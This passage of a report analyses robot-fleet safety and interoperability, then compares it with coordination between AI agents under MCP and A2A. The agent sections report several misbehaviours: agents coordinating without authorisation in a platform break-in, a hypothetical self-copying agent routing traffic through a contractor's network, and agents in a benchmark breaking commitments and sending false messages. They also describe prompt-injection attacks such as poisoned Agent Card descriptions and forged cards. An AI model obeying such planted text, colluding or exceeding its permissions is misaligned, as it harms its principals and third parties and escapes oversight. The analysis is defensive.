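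This would be harder with several makes on the floor. Suppose vendor A's forklifts wait for a manual reset after every stop, while vendor B's AMRs restart two seconds after their detection field clears. Someone who has worked with A's forklifts for a year may reach under a stopped AMR without hesitating. If it then moved, the accident would look like an ordinary case of unexpected activation, even though the mix of makes had helped cause it.

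### An accident after a software change

In May 2019, an employee was labeling pallets beside an AGV made by Messersi when it set down a pallet of tile where she was working and pinned her between two pallets. *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in The Machine Record, an online register that draws on OSHA's files, says someone had changed the AGV's software so that it treated the area as free, although the software had previously excluded it. A co-worker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed.

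One edit to a map turned a safe place to stand into a place for pallets, even though nobody moved a rack or bought a robot. The management-of-change procedure in R15.08 should catch this kind of change. It isn't clear who made the edit or whether anybody told the people who worked there, and knowing this would help another site prevent the same accident.

The entry names the AGV's maker, so individual files sometimes include this information, but one name doesn't show whether other makes were present.

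### Collisions that involve two or more robots

The Missouri accident of June 2021 is the closest of these workplace cases to a failure of coordination. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* almost certainly describes the same event, since the date and circumstances match. It adds that the second AGV hit the employee with its forks. Only the severe injury report mentions that the AGV he was working on had stalled.

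Fleet control should plan for a stalled vehicle with a person beside it. The program may have had no information that the vehicle had stalled, or it may have had that information and still sent the other vehicle down the aisle. The scanner on the moving AGV may also have missed a leg, or detected it only after the forks had reached it. If the two vehicles had separate controls, there could be another explanation. Neither account identifies the make or the control software, so all of these remain possible.

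The following month, three robots collided on a grid at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado in Erith, London, and the collision started a fire. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reports that around 800 staff left the building. The fire brigade sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters, and Ocado had to cancel orders, according to Bateman's *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (2021).

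The day after the fire, the fire brigade said the cause was unclear. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) confirmed the collision but did not explain why the robots collided. Ocado said that nobody was hurt, that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and that the site had been operational again since 18 July. BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* attributes an earlier Ocado fire, at Andover in 2019, to a fault in a battery charging unit, which set a robot's plastic lid alight.

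Erith was one company's system, so the fire there is not evidence against mixed fleets. If anything, it shows that robots can collide even when one operator runs them all. None of the three injury studies would have included the fire, even if it had happened in the United States, because they cover only injuries to people. If someone had twisted an ankle during the evacuation, an insurer might have recorded the injury, probably as a fall.

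Robots from two companies collided on a public street in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video in which a small Serve Robotics delivery robot crosses a street at night. It reaches the kerb, backs up a little and heads for the ramp. A Waymo robotaxi turning right then hits it.

Waymo told TechCrunch that its software had correctly recognised the delivery robot as an inanimate object, and that the car braked hard before making contact at 4 miles per hour (about 1.8 m/s, close to the top speed of many warehouse robots). Serve said that a remote supervisor was controlling its robot, as was its practice at crossings. Neither machine was damaged, but they stayed locked together for about a minute, blocking the street.

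The case is a limited guide to warehouses because a street has no fleet control, site operator or integrator, and one of the two robots had a human supervisor. But it shows two companies' machines each responding to the other's movements a moment too late. Spokespeople said the companies had since been in touch to avoid similar problems. The incident became public because someone filmed it and posted the video. A similar bump between two makes in a private warehouse, at walking pace and without damage, would probably end with an employee pulling the robots apart and no public record.

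OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), a machine-written summary of more recent news coverage, lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, property damage and blocked pavements. The robots belonged to Serve and Coco Robotics. Both companies' fleets were using the city's pavements, but the summary doesn't describe the fleets interfering with each other.

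### Why a low count would prove little

Even if a search of all these records found only one accident in which two makes of robot played a part, that alone would not show that mixed fleets are safe.

Most of the accident records predate mixed-vendor fleets run by common software, although sites with separate controls for each vendor existed earlier. Layne's data end in 2017 and the Ohio data in 2020, but the first live test of VDA 5050 took place in 2021.

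Injury records leave out the accidents that mixed fleets are most likely to cause. When robots block each other or collide at low speed, the usual result is a delay or a bent panel. An injury may follow only when someone goes to free them. Many users also keep different vendors' robots apart, or run them slowly near each other, because they expect trouble. A low injury count would partly reflect this caution and could rise if users relaxed it.

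Small numbers are a problem even with perfect records. Suppose that one in twenty of the hours mobile robots worked from 2015 to 2022 was in a mixed fleet. If mixed fleets were exactly as dangerous as others, about one of the 23 accidents in the severe injury data should have happened in one. If they were three times as dangerous per hour, their expected share would be:

(3 × 0.05) / (3 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 13.6%

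That is about three accidents out of 23. With an average of three, one accident or none would still occur about one time in six. So even if every report had listed the robots' makes, a single mixed-fleet accident would be weak evidence against a threefold risk. The share of one in twenty is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real share.

A single site has even less data. If the example warehouse ran both fleets and averaged 1.5 injuries a year, or three every two years, the chance of having none in two years would be e⁻³, about 5%. Two years without an injury are therefore reasonable evidence against a rate above 1.5 a year, but that rate would be terrible for a small warehouse. To support a claim of less than one injury in ten years with the same confidence, the site would need about thirty years without one.

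None of this suggests that mixed fleets are dangerous. The same gaps mean that the Missouri accident can't be used as proof that they are, since the two AGVs may well have been the same model.

### What a useful report would contain

Hours of operation are the most valuable missing figure, because accident rates can't be calculated without them. Ideally, sites would separately record the hours robots spend in areas shared with another vendor's fleet. Fleet control software could easily log these hours, since it already tracks the robots' positions.

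Recording near misses would help because injuries are so few. If a site has one injury in ten years but two hundred emergency manoeuvres a year, it can learn something from the manoeuvres within months. Near misses need a definition that software can apply, or the count will mainly reflect how willing staff are to report them. One option is to count every protective stop that another moving robot triggers. Many of these stops will be harmless, but a sudden increase at one crossing would be worth investigating.

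Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number, and Sanders and colleagues want more structured and detailed descriptions. A report on an accident in a fleet needs more than the model of the robot that hit someone. The table lists what a fuller form could include.

| Entry | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Make, model and software version of every robot within 10 m | Did another vendor's robot play a part, even as an obstacle? |
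| Each robot's last order, and the program that sent it | Did two controllers release the same space? |
| Speed, operating mode and active detection field | Could the robot have stopped in time? |
| Stops, restarts and lost connections in the previous five minutes | Did a robot restart by itself, or did fleet control rely on an old position? |
| Changes to layout, loads or software in the previous month | Did the risk assessment still match the site? |
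| Injury, damage, or minutes of blockage | How many harmless events occur for each injury? |
| Hours that each fleet ran that month | How often do such events happen per hour? |

A shift supervisor who is helping an injured colleague can't record all of this, so most of it would have to come from logs. VDA 5050 state messages already contain part of it, and a fleet control could automatically save the last few minutes of them after any collision. If each vendor's robots have their own fleet control, someone would need the logs from both vendors and would have to correct for any difference between their clocks before working out which robot moved first.

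Vendors may resist a public list of accidents by make, since it could reduce their sales or lead to lawsuits. Giving each make a code number in the published data would partly address this, because researchers could tell that two makes were present without learning which. Even a yes-or-no box for "robots from more than one maker in the area" would improve the data without revealing trade secrets.

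Thorough investigations can fill some of the remaining gaps. The programme behind the Washington report studies individual deaths in depth, and Schoonover and colleagues describe its investigations as voluntary and anonymous, which may make companies more willing to talk. But in 2019 only seven states had agreements with NIOSH under the programme. Because it concentrates on deaths, it would also miss a robot jam that someone clears safely, even though a similar jam could injure the next person.

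## How is compatibility tested, and how are the commands secured?

Accident records contain little about mixed fleets, so a buyer has to judge compatibility from vendors' claims and from tests before the robots start work. Claims of VDA 5050 compatibility generally come from the vendors themselves, as no independent body appears to certify robots or fleet control software for it. The standard also doesn't cover validation or acceptance. Certification is possible in principle, since only certified partners implement omlox, a standard for locating objects in factories, according to *Identification of requirements and opportunities for new types of standardized interfaces* (Franke, Lünsch and colleagues, 2023).

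### What a compatibility claim covers

A vendor's claim to support VDA5050 may include features it has only planned. Edwards (2025), in *Seegrid supports VDA5050 to enable interoperability for modern industrial automation environments*, reports that Seegrid, an AMR maker, had begun to deliver basic functions and expected full compliance in 2026. A customer would still have to ask which version of the standard Seegrid meant.

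Full compliance also requires less than it seems to, because VDA makes only three actions compulsory for every robot: cancelling an order, pausing and ending a pause. A robot's factsheet can mark an optional field as required for that robot to work properly. If vendor B's AMRs need such a field and the fleet control never sends it, both products may follow the recommendation and still not work together. The factsheet can also set limits. If B's AMRs accept at most 20 nodes in an order and the fleet control sends 30, someone has to reprogram the fleet control.

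Companies can also interpret the same field differently. An order can specify how far from a node a robot may stop. An engineer at the software company Idealworks, interviewed in *VDA 5050 and the Path to Seamless Automation* (Kuehn, 2024), says that some companies measured this deviation from the exact position on the floor, while others related it to how accurately their robot could reach that position. Suppose the order allows 30 cm and the robot's own positioning error is up to 10 cm. A maker that added the two could let its robot stop 40 cm away, perhaps with its front in a crossing. Version 3.0.0 defines the permitted area as an ellipse, but this doesn't change robots already in use.

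Software can check message formats against published schemas. VDA says the official PDF takes precedence if a schema differs from it, so a message can pass the automatic check and still be wrong. Makers could avoid some of these differences by sharing code. Fraunhofer IML offers a free library, libVDA5050++, that contains the control logic and connects to a maker's existing vehicle software.

MiR advertises VDA 5050 as a way to add robots "without custom integration work", but KIT writes that "onboarding is necessary" and that VDA 5050 provides the tools for it. KIT's account is more believable, since the institute has no reason to make onboarding sound harder than it is. A buyer would do better to attach the factsheet and the exact version number to the contract than to rely on the word "compatible".

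### The Mesh-Up trials

The best-known public trials are the AGV Mesh-Ups, which VDMA has organised since 2021. The table draws on accounts by participants and organisers: KION Group's *AGV Mesh-Up* (2021), SAFELOG (2023), VDMA's *AGV Mesh-Up 2023* and *Mobile Robots in Production*, and Fraunhofer IML's report on 2024.

| Event | Fleet control | Robots | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dortmund, March 2021 | KION | 6, from six makers | Drove on a common layout |
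| Dortmund, March 2023 | KINEXON one day, Siemens the next | 9, from nine makers | Picked up and set down loads, stored them in two racks |
| Dortmund, April 2024 | SYNAOS, running in the cloud | 8, from different makers | Carried goods around a 500 m² course |
| Munich, June 2025 | MHP | At least 8, from seven suppliers | Moved full and empty carriers along a model production line |

The 2023 trial is the most informative because the same nine robots worked with a different company's fleet control each day. VDMA points out that the 2025 event did not include a live change of software.

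In 2023, the companies spent two days on setup and test drives for a two-day trial. SAFELOG lists five colleagues on site and another five from its software team, who took turns looking after the company's single AGV. Some of them were there mainly to talk to visitors, but few warehouse robots have this many people looking after them.

None of these accounts mentions a failure, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the writers organised or took part in the events and give no figures for stops, lost messages or human interventions. The entry rules also favour robots that already work. According to automatica's *Application Mobile Robots in Production*, only VDMA members with VDA 5050-compatible devices can take part. The next Mesh-Up is due in June 2027, according to automatica's *Mobility, Flexibility, Productivity*, and would be much more useful to buyers if those figures were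 published.

The 2021 trial also included a vehicle from STILL, a KION brand. In the same interview, KION Group managers say that customers who combine KION's fleet control with STILL vehicles will get functions beyond those in VDA 5050. A user who mixes brands may therefore give up some functions.

### The integration work that remains

At a factory in Weener, Germany, the ventilation and fire protection company Wildeboer runs six Jungheinrich AGVs and one SOTO robot under a single control system. Kollmorgen's *Labor Shortage Driving Need for Automation*, a success story from the supplier of the AGVs' software, reports more than 83 pallet and cage transports and 22 small-load transports an hour. It doesn't say how long integration took or how much it cost, but it acknowledges that VDA 5050 can involve "technical complexity" when vehicle types, software and operating requirements have to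 fit together. SOTO's maker, Magazino, belongs to Jungheinrich, so integrating these robots was probably easier than integrating robots from two competitors.

According to Franke and colleagues, several fleet control products already support VDA 5050, but much work remains because each additional link, for example to a warehouse management system or a lift, has to be custom-built. They argue that small and medium-sized companies often lack the expertise, staff and money for this. At the example site, connecting the goods lift could easily take more work than connecting the ten AMRs.

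Old software is another obstacle. *Connector software*, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), describes building VDA 5050 into existing systems as "very complex". TUM and Idealworks wrote a free connector to help, but they built it for version 1.1 of the standard.

VDA 5050 seems to be easier to implement in a new system. Students in a course at KIT used it to build a working system of robots and fleet control in three weeks, first in simulation and then with real robots. They had access to the standard's technical leaders and did not have to connect a fifteen-year-old AGV line.

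### ASTM and NIST test methods

F45, the mobile robot committee of the American standards organisation ASTM, developed its test methods with help from researchers at NIST. In F3244, a robot drives repeatedly through a defined area with little clearance. F3499 tests how well a robot docks, and F3243 describes how to disrupt a robot's communications during a test. The methods give buyers a common way to measure performance, but buyers must decide what is good enough.

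These three do not test whether robots from different makers can share an aisle. A user could adapt them, for instance by repeating the navigation test with one of B's AMRs while A's forklifts cross its path and the network drops messages. Van Duijkeren and colleagues consider testing the integrated system essential, because one small fault can make more modern robots perform worse than traditional AGVs.

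### Acceptance tests at the site

The table of contents that DIN provides for a guideline on accepting AGV systems lists a vehicle acceptance, a functional test, a coupling test and a test run. The coupling test presumably covers connections to other systems. To test compliance with VDA 5050, the integrator could send each make of robot messages that are deliberately hard to handle and compare the responses with the rules in version 3.0.0.

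| Test | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Send the same order update twice | Ignore the copy and carry on |
| Send different content under the current update's number | Keep the old order and report a warning |
| Send an update to an order that fleet control has cancelled | Reject it and report a warning |
| Request a lifting height the robot can't reach | Reject the order and report a warning |
| Include an optional field the robot can't use | Reject the order and report a critical error |
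| Disconnect the robot from the broker | Drive to the last released node |

The second test matters most for traffic, because fleet control relies on released routes staying fixed. Two fleets could pass all six tests and still jam at the crossing, so the test run should include the busiest hour with both makes of robot operating.

### Who may send an order

Tests like these assume that the messages come from fleet control, which a robot can't check directly. The messages identify the robot they are for, but VDA 5050 doesn't require the sender to sign them. The standard leaves security to the configuration of the message broker, to which robots typically connect through TLS, the encryption that also protects websites.

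In a well-configured system, protection works in three steps:

1. The robot checks the broker's certificate, to make sure it has reached the right server.
2. The broker checks the identity of every program that connects, for example with a separate key for each robot and one for fleet control.
3. The broker checks whether that program may publish on the topic it is trying to use.

The third step is easy to neglect, because the fleet works just as well without it. The topic names that VDA suggests include each robot's maker and serial number, which makes it fairly simple to write precise rules. At the example site, they could look like this:

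| Program | May publish | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet control | Orders, immediate commands, zones, answers to requests | Everything the robots report |
| Each robot | Its own state, factsheet, position and connection status | Messages for that robot |
| Shift supervisor's screen | Nothing | States and positions |

If vendor A's service technicians use the same login as fleet control, the broker can't tell them apart, and a technician could mistakenly send an order from a laptop to one of vendor B's AMRs. The robot would still stop for a person, but the order could send it into a space reserved for another robot or park it in front of an emergency exit.

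### One broker for every make

All orders and reports pass through the broker, so if it fails, robots of every make are affected at once. Fleet control also stops receiving notices that a robot has lost its connection, so it has to infer from its own lost connection that it can't reach any of the robots.

HiveMQ's *Reference architecture for VDA5050* calls the broker the key component and notes that VDA 5050 does not explain how to build a system around it. HiveMQ sells brokers, but the point is fair. A common precaution is to run the broker on a cluster of servers that share the work, so that the others continue if one breaks down. A cluster doesn't help against an expired certificate or a stolen password, because all its servers accept the same certificates and passwords. VDMA reports that the fleet control ran in the cloud in the 2024 Mesh-Up, an arrangement that makes the site's internet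 connection another shared point of failure.

### A weakness in a hospital fleet server

In April 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed five vulnerabilities in the server that controls Aethon's TUG robots, which deliver medicines and supplies in hospitals. The most serious one let anyone who could reach the server over the network take control of robots without logging in. Another let an outsider create an administrator account. Aethon fixed the vulnerabilities in version 24 of the server software.

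The server gave control to people it had not identified, which shows why checking identities and permissions matters. The robots all came from one maker, and the weakness had nothing to do with VDA 5050, but a similar weakness in a mixed fleet under one fleet control could expose every vendor's robots, including those whose own software is secure.

### What the law and security standards require

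The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including robots and most fleet control software. It puts most duties on the manufacturer, who must assess the security risks, deliver the product with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. According to Kollmorgen, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. VDMA warns that mobile robots that do not conform will not get the CE mark they need for sale in the EU.

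IEC 62443, a series of voluntary standards for the security of industrial control systems, also covers integrators and users.

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker, fleet control supplier | Secure design, updates, reporting | Secure development (Part 4-1) and component security (Part 4-2) |
| Integrator | A manufacturer's duties if it sells a product under its own name or substantially modifies one | Secure integration and maintenance services (Part 2-4) |
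| User | Generally none | A security programme for the site (Part 2-1) |

These duties may not cover the broker's configuration. Its supplier may deliver it with secure settings, but an integrator may then give all the robots the same password to save time. The Act probably doesn't make the integrator responsible for this, so the user should put the broker's access rules in the contract and check them at acceptance.

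Security updates can also conflict with the management of change. Suppose vendor B releases an update that closes a serious vulnerability in its AMRs. Waiting for a full review leaves the AMRs vulnerable for weeks, but if the user installs the update overnight, they may behave differently at the crossing the next morning. A reasonable compromise is to update one AMR, repeat the message tests, and let it drive among A's forklifts for a shift before updating the other nine. The user has to arrange this, because neither the Act nor IEC 62443 requires B to test its update with another vendor's robots.

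## How do AI agents from different developers divide coordination today?

AI agents pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. They increasingly work alongside agents from other developers, often with no single company in charge. Two open protocols cover much of the communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. Both define messages in detail, but mostly leave it to the companies that run the agents to prevent conflicting actions and settle who pays for harm.

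### Where the agents meet

Programmers on one team can use coding agents from different developers in the same code repository. The agents can all read AGENTS.md, a file in an open format for guiding coding agents. The format is listed in *Projects* by the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts both protocols. The file might contain the command for running the tests, but it doesn't carry messages between agents. For example, one agent might rename a function while another, working on its own copy of the code, adds a call to the old name in a different file. Version control software flags edits to the same lines, so it would merge these edits without a warning and the program would break.

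In company software, agents from different developers mostly coordinate when an agent in one product hands a question or task to an agent in another. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) names ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP among the companies that use A2A to connect workflows across their products. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the cloud data company Eon describes its own use of A2A. Eon's assistant passes questions to specialist agents, about twenty of which run inside one service and need no protocol. Eon moved to A2A when three agents had to run elsewhere. The hardest case was the third, which a customer's team might build on a framework Eon doesn't run, with source code Eon will never see.

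In an online purchase, one agent acts for a buyer who wants a low price and another for a seller who wants a high one. A2A can carry the request and the order confirmation but not the payment. Google Cloud and PayPal are building payment authorisation as a separate layer alongside A2A, according to *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026).

It is unclear how often any of this happens between companies. The A2A project reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is in production use in supply chains and financial services. But *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) counts only five users among 22 AI firms. *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (Dougherty, 2026) recommends the protocol but describes its usage as low, and says that even the most advanced multi-agent workflows still run on a single machine. These accounts are compatible, because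 a company can build A2A into its product long before customers use it to reach another company's agents.

### Who governs the protocols

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025, with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), it had 305 member organisations by October 2026.

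| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Connects an agent to | Tools and data | Another agent |
| Origin | Anthropic, November 2024 | Google, April 2025 |
| Joined AAIF | December 2025 | August 2026 |
| Current version | Revision of 28 July 2026 | 1.0, fixed in March 2026 |
| How abilities are listed | As tools | As skills on an "Agent Card" |
| Long-running work | Tasks, an optional extension | Tasks, the basic unit of work |

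*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the July revision of MCP as the largest since its launch. The revision came with a formal policy for retiring old features. Three features that it retires will keep working for at least twelve months, according to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A2A's move to version 1.0 was more disruptive because it changed the message format, which broke every program written to read the old one. An agent can offer both versions, but it treats a request that doesn't name a version as version 0.3. In August 2026, five months after the release of version 1.0, Eon still used 0.3.

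### How an agent states its abilities and identity

An A2A agent publishes its Agent Card as a file at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, provider, skills, network addresses and accepted login methods. Each skill has a description, tags and often example requests, but A2A doesn't define what a skill means. Ghumare points out that matching a task to an agent therefore still requires a language model or a hand-written list.

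At Eon, a customer's administrator pastes in an agent's address and login details. The software imports the skills listed on the agent's card, and a language model uses these descriptions to decide which agent gets a question. An agent that exaggerates its abilities could therefore get questions it can't answer.

Providers can choose whether to sign their cards cryptographically. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that clients (the programs or agents that send requests) verify a signature before trusting a card. Ghumare describes two attacks from a write-up by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In "shadowing", a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. In "context poisoning", the card's descriptions contain hidden instructions for the language model that reads them. A valid signature shows that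 nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it. The client still has to decide whether to trust that owner, and the descriptions may be inaccurate even if the owner is honest.

Many published cards don't have the right format. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers with a card at the standard address, but only 258 of the cards (61%) conform to version 1.0.

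### One delegated task, step by step

Suppose the company that runs the example warehouse uses a purchasing agent from one developer, and its parts supplier uses a sales agent from another. The purchasing agent has to order 40 drive wheels for the AMRs at €150 each. The supplier requires a named person to approve any order above €5,000.

| Step | Message or action | Task state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
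| 1 | The purchasing agent reads the sales agent's card and checks its signature | No task yet |
| 2 | It sends a request for 40 drive wheels | Working |
| 3 | The sales agent reports that there are two types of wheel and asks for a choice | Input required |
| 4 | The purchasing agent sends its choice with the same task ID | Working |
| 5 | The sales agent reports that the order comes to €6,000 and needs approval | Authorisation required |
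| 6 | The purchasing manager approves it on the supplier's website | Working |
| 7 | The sales agent delivers an order confirmation | Completed |

The purchasing agent obtains its login details separately before step 2 and sends them with every request. The sales agent creates the task and gives it an ID. It may then use MCP to look up the stock, but the purchasing agent can't see this. A2A is designed for agents that don't share their plans, memory or tools.

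The purchasing agent can follow progress by asking repeatedly, by keeping a connection open, or by registering an address for notifications. It may miss some progress messages if it disconnects and reconnects, so the specification warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information. Results belong in an "artifact", such as the order confirmation in step 7.

Step 6 takes place outside A2A. By default, the approval or password must reach the sales agent through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read credentials passed along it. If the purchasing agent were working for another agent, it could put its own task into the same waiting state and pass the request to that agent. Ghumare adds that the waiting state grants no permission, and that an approval given during one interruption doesn't automatically cover later requests in the same task.

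### When the task fails or someone cancels it

An A2A task can end in four states: completed, canceled, rejected (the agent declined the work) or failed (the work ended in an error). The agent doing the work reports the state, and A2A does not independently check that report. If the sales agent orders 40 wheels of the wrong type, it can still report the task as completed.

A lost reply is more troublesome. Suppose the supplier receives the request in step 2, but the connection breaks before the purchasing agent gets the task ID. If the purchasing agent resends the request, the supplier might fill the order twice and ship 80 wheels. The sales agent can recognise a duplicate by its message ID, but the A2A Protocol specification makes this check optional. It would be safer for the purchasing agent to request a list of its tasks and look for the order there before resending.

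The specification is also inconsistent about when an agent should reply. One passage requires the agent to answer a request immediately, while another makes it wait by default until the task has ended or needs input. A purchasing agent built to expect an immediate reply could assume during a long wait that its request was lost, and order the wheels twice.

The specification requires the sales agent to try to cancel work when asked, but the attempt may fail because the work has already finished or reached a stage at which the agent can't stop it. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, a manual page for a framework for building agents, warns that the status "canceled" only acknowledges the intent to cancel and doesn't prove that the worker has stopped. The status also doesn't mean that earlier steps have been reversed, so if the sales agent has booked a truck, someone still has to cancel the booking.

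MCP handles long jobs in much the same way. Copes explains in *MCP is now stateless* that the tool's server decides whether a request becomes a task, and that the agent can then check the task's progress, supply missing input or request cancellation.

### Whose permission counts

For every request, A2A 1.0 requires an agent to check that the caller is allowed to see or change the task, so a caller cannot cancel a task just by knowing its ID. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) adds that this check must come before any database query that might reveal that a task exists.

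Each agent's operator sets the rules for that check. One supplier might let any agent from the warehouse company cancel the company's orders, while another might accept a cancellation only from the agent that placed the order. Both would conform to A2A, and the purchasing agent might not discover the difference until it urgently needed to cancel an order.

Eon found a more basic gap in A2A, which has no standard field for the person behind a request. The right answer can depend on who is asking. At Eon, for example, the definition of "active customer" can differ by team and region. Without the person's identity, the remote agent answers as a general service account. Eon put the user's name into an identifier meant for grouping related messages, which works because Eon controls both ends. A2A version 1.0 discourages clients from inventing this identifier unless they know how the other side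 will process it, so the workaround is a poor fit for agents from companies that have never worked together.

*Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) calls this the hard part of connecting agents and warns of a "confused deputy", a program with broad rights that uses them for someone who lacks them. For example, a trainee at the warehouse might ask an assistant for a supplier's contract prices. The assistant passes the request to the finance agent, which can open the contract even though the trainee can't. The request is valid and comes from a trusted assistant, so the finance agent has no reason to refuse unless the request also identifies the trainee.

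### Conflicting actions, stopping and harm

An A2A task links one client to one agent, and a client can list only the tasks it is allowed to see. Suppose the supplier has 60 wheels, and purchasing agents from two companies each order 40 at the same time. If the sales agent checks the stock for both orders before it reserves wheels for either, it will accept both and be 20 wheels short. Neither purchasing agent can detect the conflict. A2A has no message for reserving something that two tasks need and no rule for which task goes first, so the supplier's own stock system has to prevent overselling.

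The same problem can arise with MCP when two agents edit one customer record through the same server. The later edit may overwrite the earlier one unless the server locks the record or rejects edits based on an old copy. Both are standard database techniques, but each server's developer has to build them in.

A2A also has no command for stopping everything an agent has started. If the purchasing agent malfunctions with 30 orders open at five suppliers, someone has to get a task list from each supplier and send 30 cancellations. A supplier's agent may have passed part of an order to a courier's agent, and the specification doesn't appear to require the supplier's agent to forward the cancellation. The warehouse company could shut down its purchasing agent instead, but the suppliers' agents would keep working on the orders they already had.

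**Responsibility for harm** is outside the specification, although it recommends audit trails for sensitive operations, which would help establish what each agent did. The law may help only in some cases. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, compensates people for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, but it wouldn't compensate a company for 40 unwanted wheels. The buyer and the supplier would need to agree in their contract who bears that loss, and whether an order is binding if an agent placed it by mistake.

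### Official work on agent standards

The main official effort in the United States is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched in early 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: supporting industry-developed standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity.

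NIST requested public comments on securing agents by 9 March and on an identity concept paper by 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It also planned listening sessions about barriers to adopting AI, including in finance. As of early December 2026, the initiative does not seem to have produced a finished standard for agents. It leaves much of the drafting to industry, so NIST is more likely to influence protocols such as MCP and A2A than to replace them. Its comment topics, security and identity, match the gap that Eon found, but they don't cover the case of two orders for the same wheels.

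### Evidence on failures between agents

The most comprehensive overview is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. It distinguishes three kinds of failure by what the agents want:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together, like the two coding agents that broke a program.
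- **Conflict:** agents with different goals harm each other or third parties, for instance by competing for a scarce resource.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

The report mostly analyses risks rather than measuring how often they occur, but one case study resembles the problem of coordinating agents from different developers. The researchers trained language models on the driving conventions of different countries and then had them make way for an emergency vehicle. The specialised models usually failed to clear the road together, while models without this training rarely failed. Each convention works when everyone follows it, so testing each model only with copies of itself would not have revealed the problem.

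*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures miscoordination in software work with more than 600 tasks based on real open-source projects. In each task, two coding agents add different features to the same program. The features can be built separately but may clash if the agents don't coordinate. On average, the success rate was 30% lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both parts.

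The agents' messages to each other were often vague, badly timed or wrong. Agents also broke commitments and misjudged their partners' plans. A shared message format would not fix these problems, because a correctly formatted message can still be false about who is editing a file. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the gap may be smaller today. The study also measured finished code, which people can test before using, but an agent that places orders or changes customer records can do damage before anyone checks its work.

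The evaluation organisation METR investigated a July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found that AI agents had coordinated extensively without authorisation. All of these agents came from one developer, OpenAI.

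## Which lessons from robot fleets hold for AI agents, and which do not?

Two agents that edit the same customer record can interfere with each other, much as two robots can in a corridor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares shared systems for agents with traffic lights and licence plates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, compares agreements between companies with the aviation rules that let an airline fly from Sydney to Singapore under two national regulators. The comparison with robot fleets goes further than these, so the conclusions below are inferences, and experiments on agents support only some of them.

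### How agents differ from robots

An agent can run as many copies at once, whereas a robot is in one place, where anyone on the floor can see it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and together they route the connection through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist by the time the FBI calls. Reid and colleagues point out that copies also share flaws. Robots of the same model do too, but a warehouse can't expand its fleet from ten AMRs to ten thousand overnight.

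A stopped robot is usually safe, even if it is in the way. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer may have taken money out of one account without paying it into the other. An agent's safe state depends on the task, and for many tasks nobody has defined one.

Robots also take orders in a fixed form, so a note stuck to a pallet can't redirect a forklift. Agents read ordinary language, so a web page or an email can contain text that an agent treats as an instruction. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

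Robots from competing vendors work for the same user, who can decide, for example, that pallets go before bins. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent work for companies that want different prices, and there may be nobody above them to set priorities. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one company governs, agents whose companies have agreed on common rules, and agents that deal with unknown parties on the open internet. Robot fleets offer little guidance for the last group, because nearly every warehouse has a user who can set rules. When Reid and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026, they also found that businesses rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, so much of what follows concerns systems that companies are only starting to build.

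| Lesson | In robot fleets | For agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common message format does not make a system safe | VDA 5050 leaves out safety and traffic rules | Valid messages can still mislead or conflict | Holds, at least as strongly |
| Each unit needs a safeguard that works without the coordinator | Scanner, safety controller and brakes | Limits in the service that carries out the action | Holds in part, as there is no general brake |
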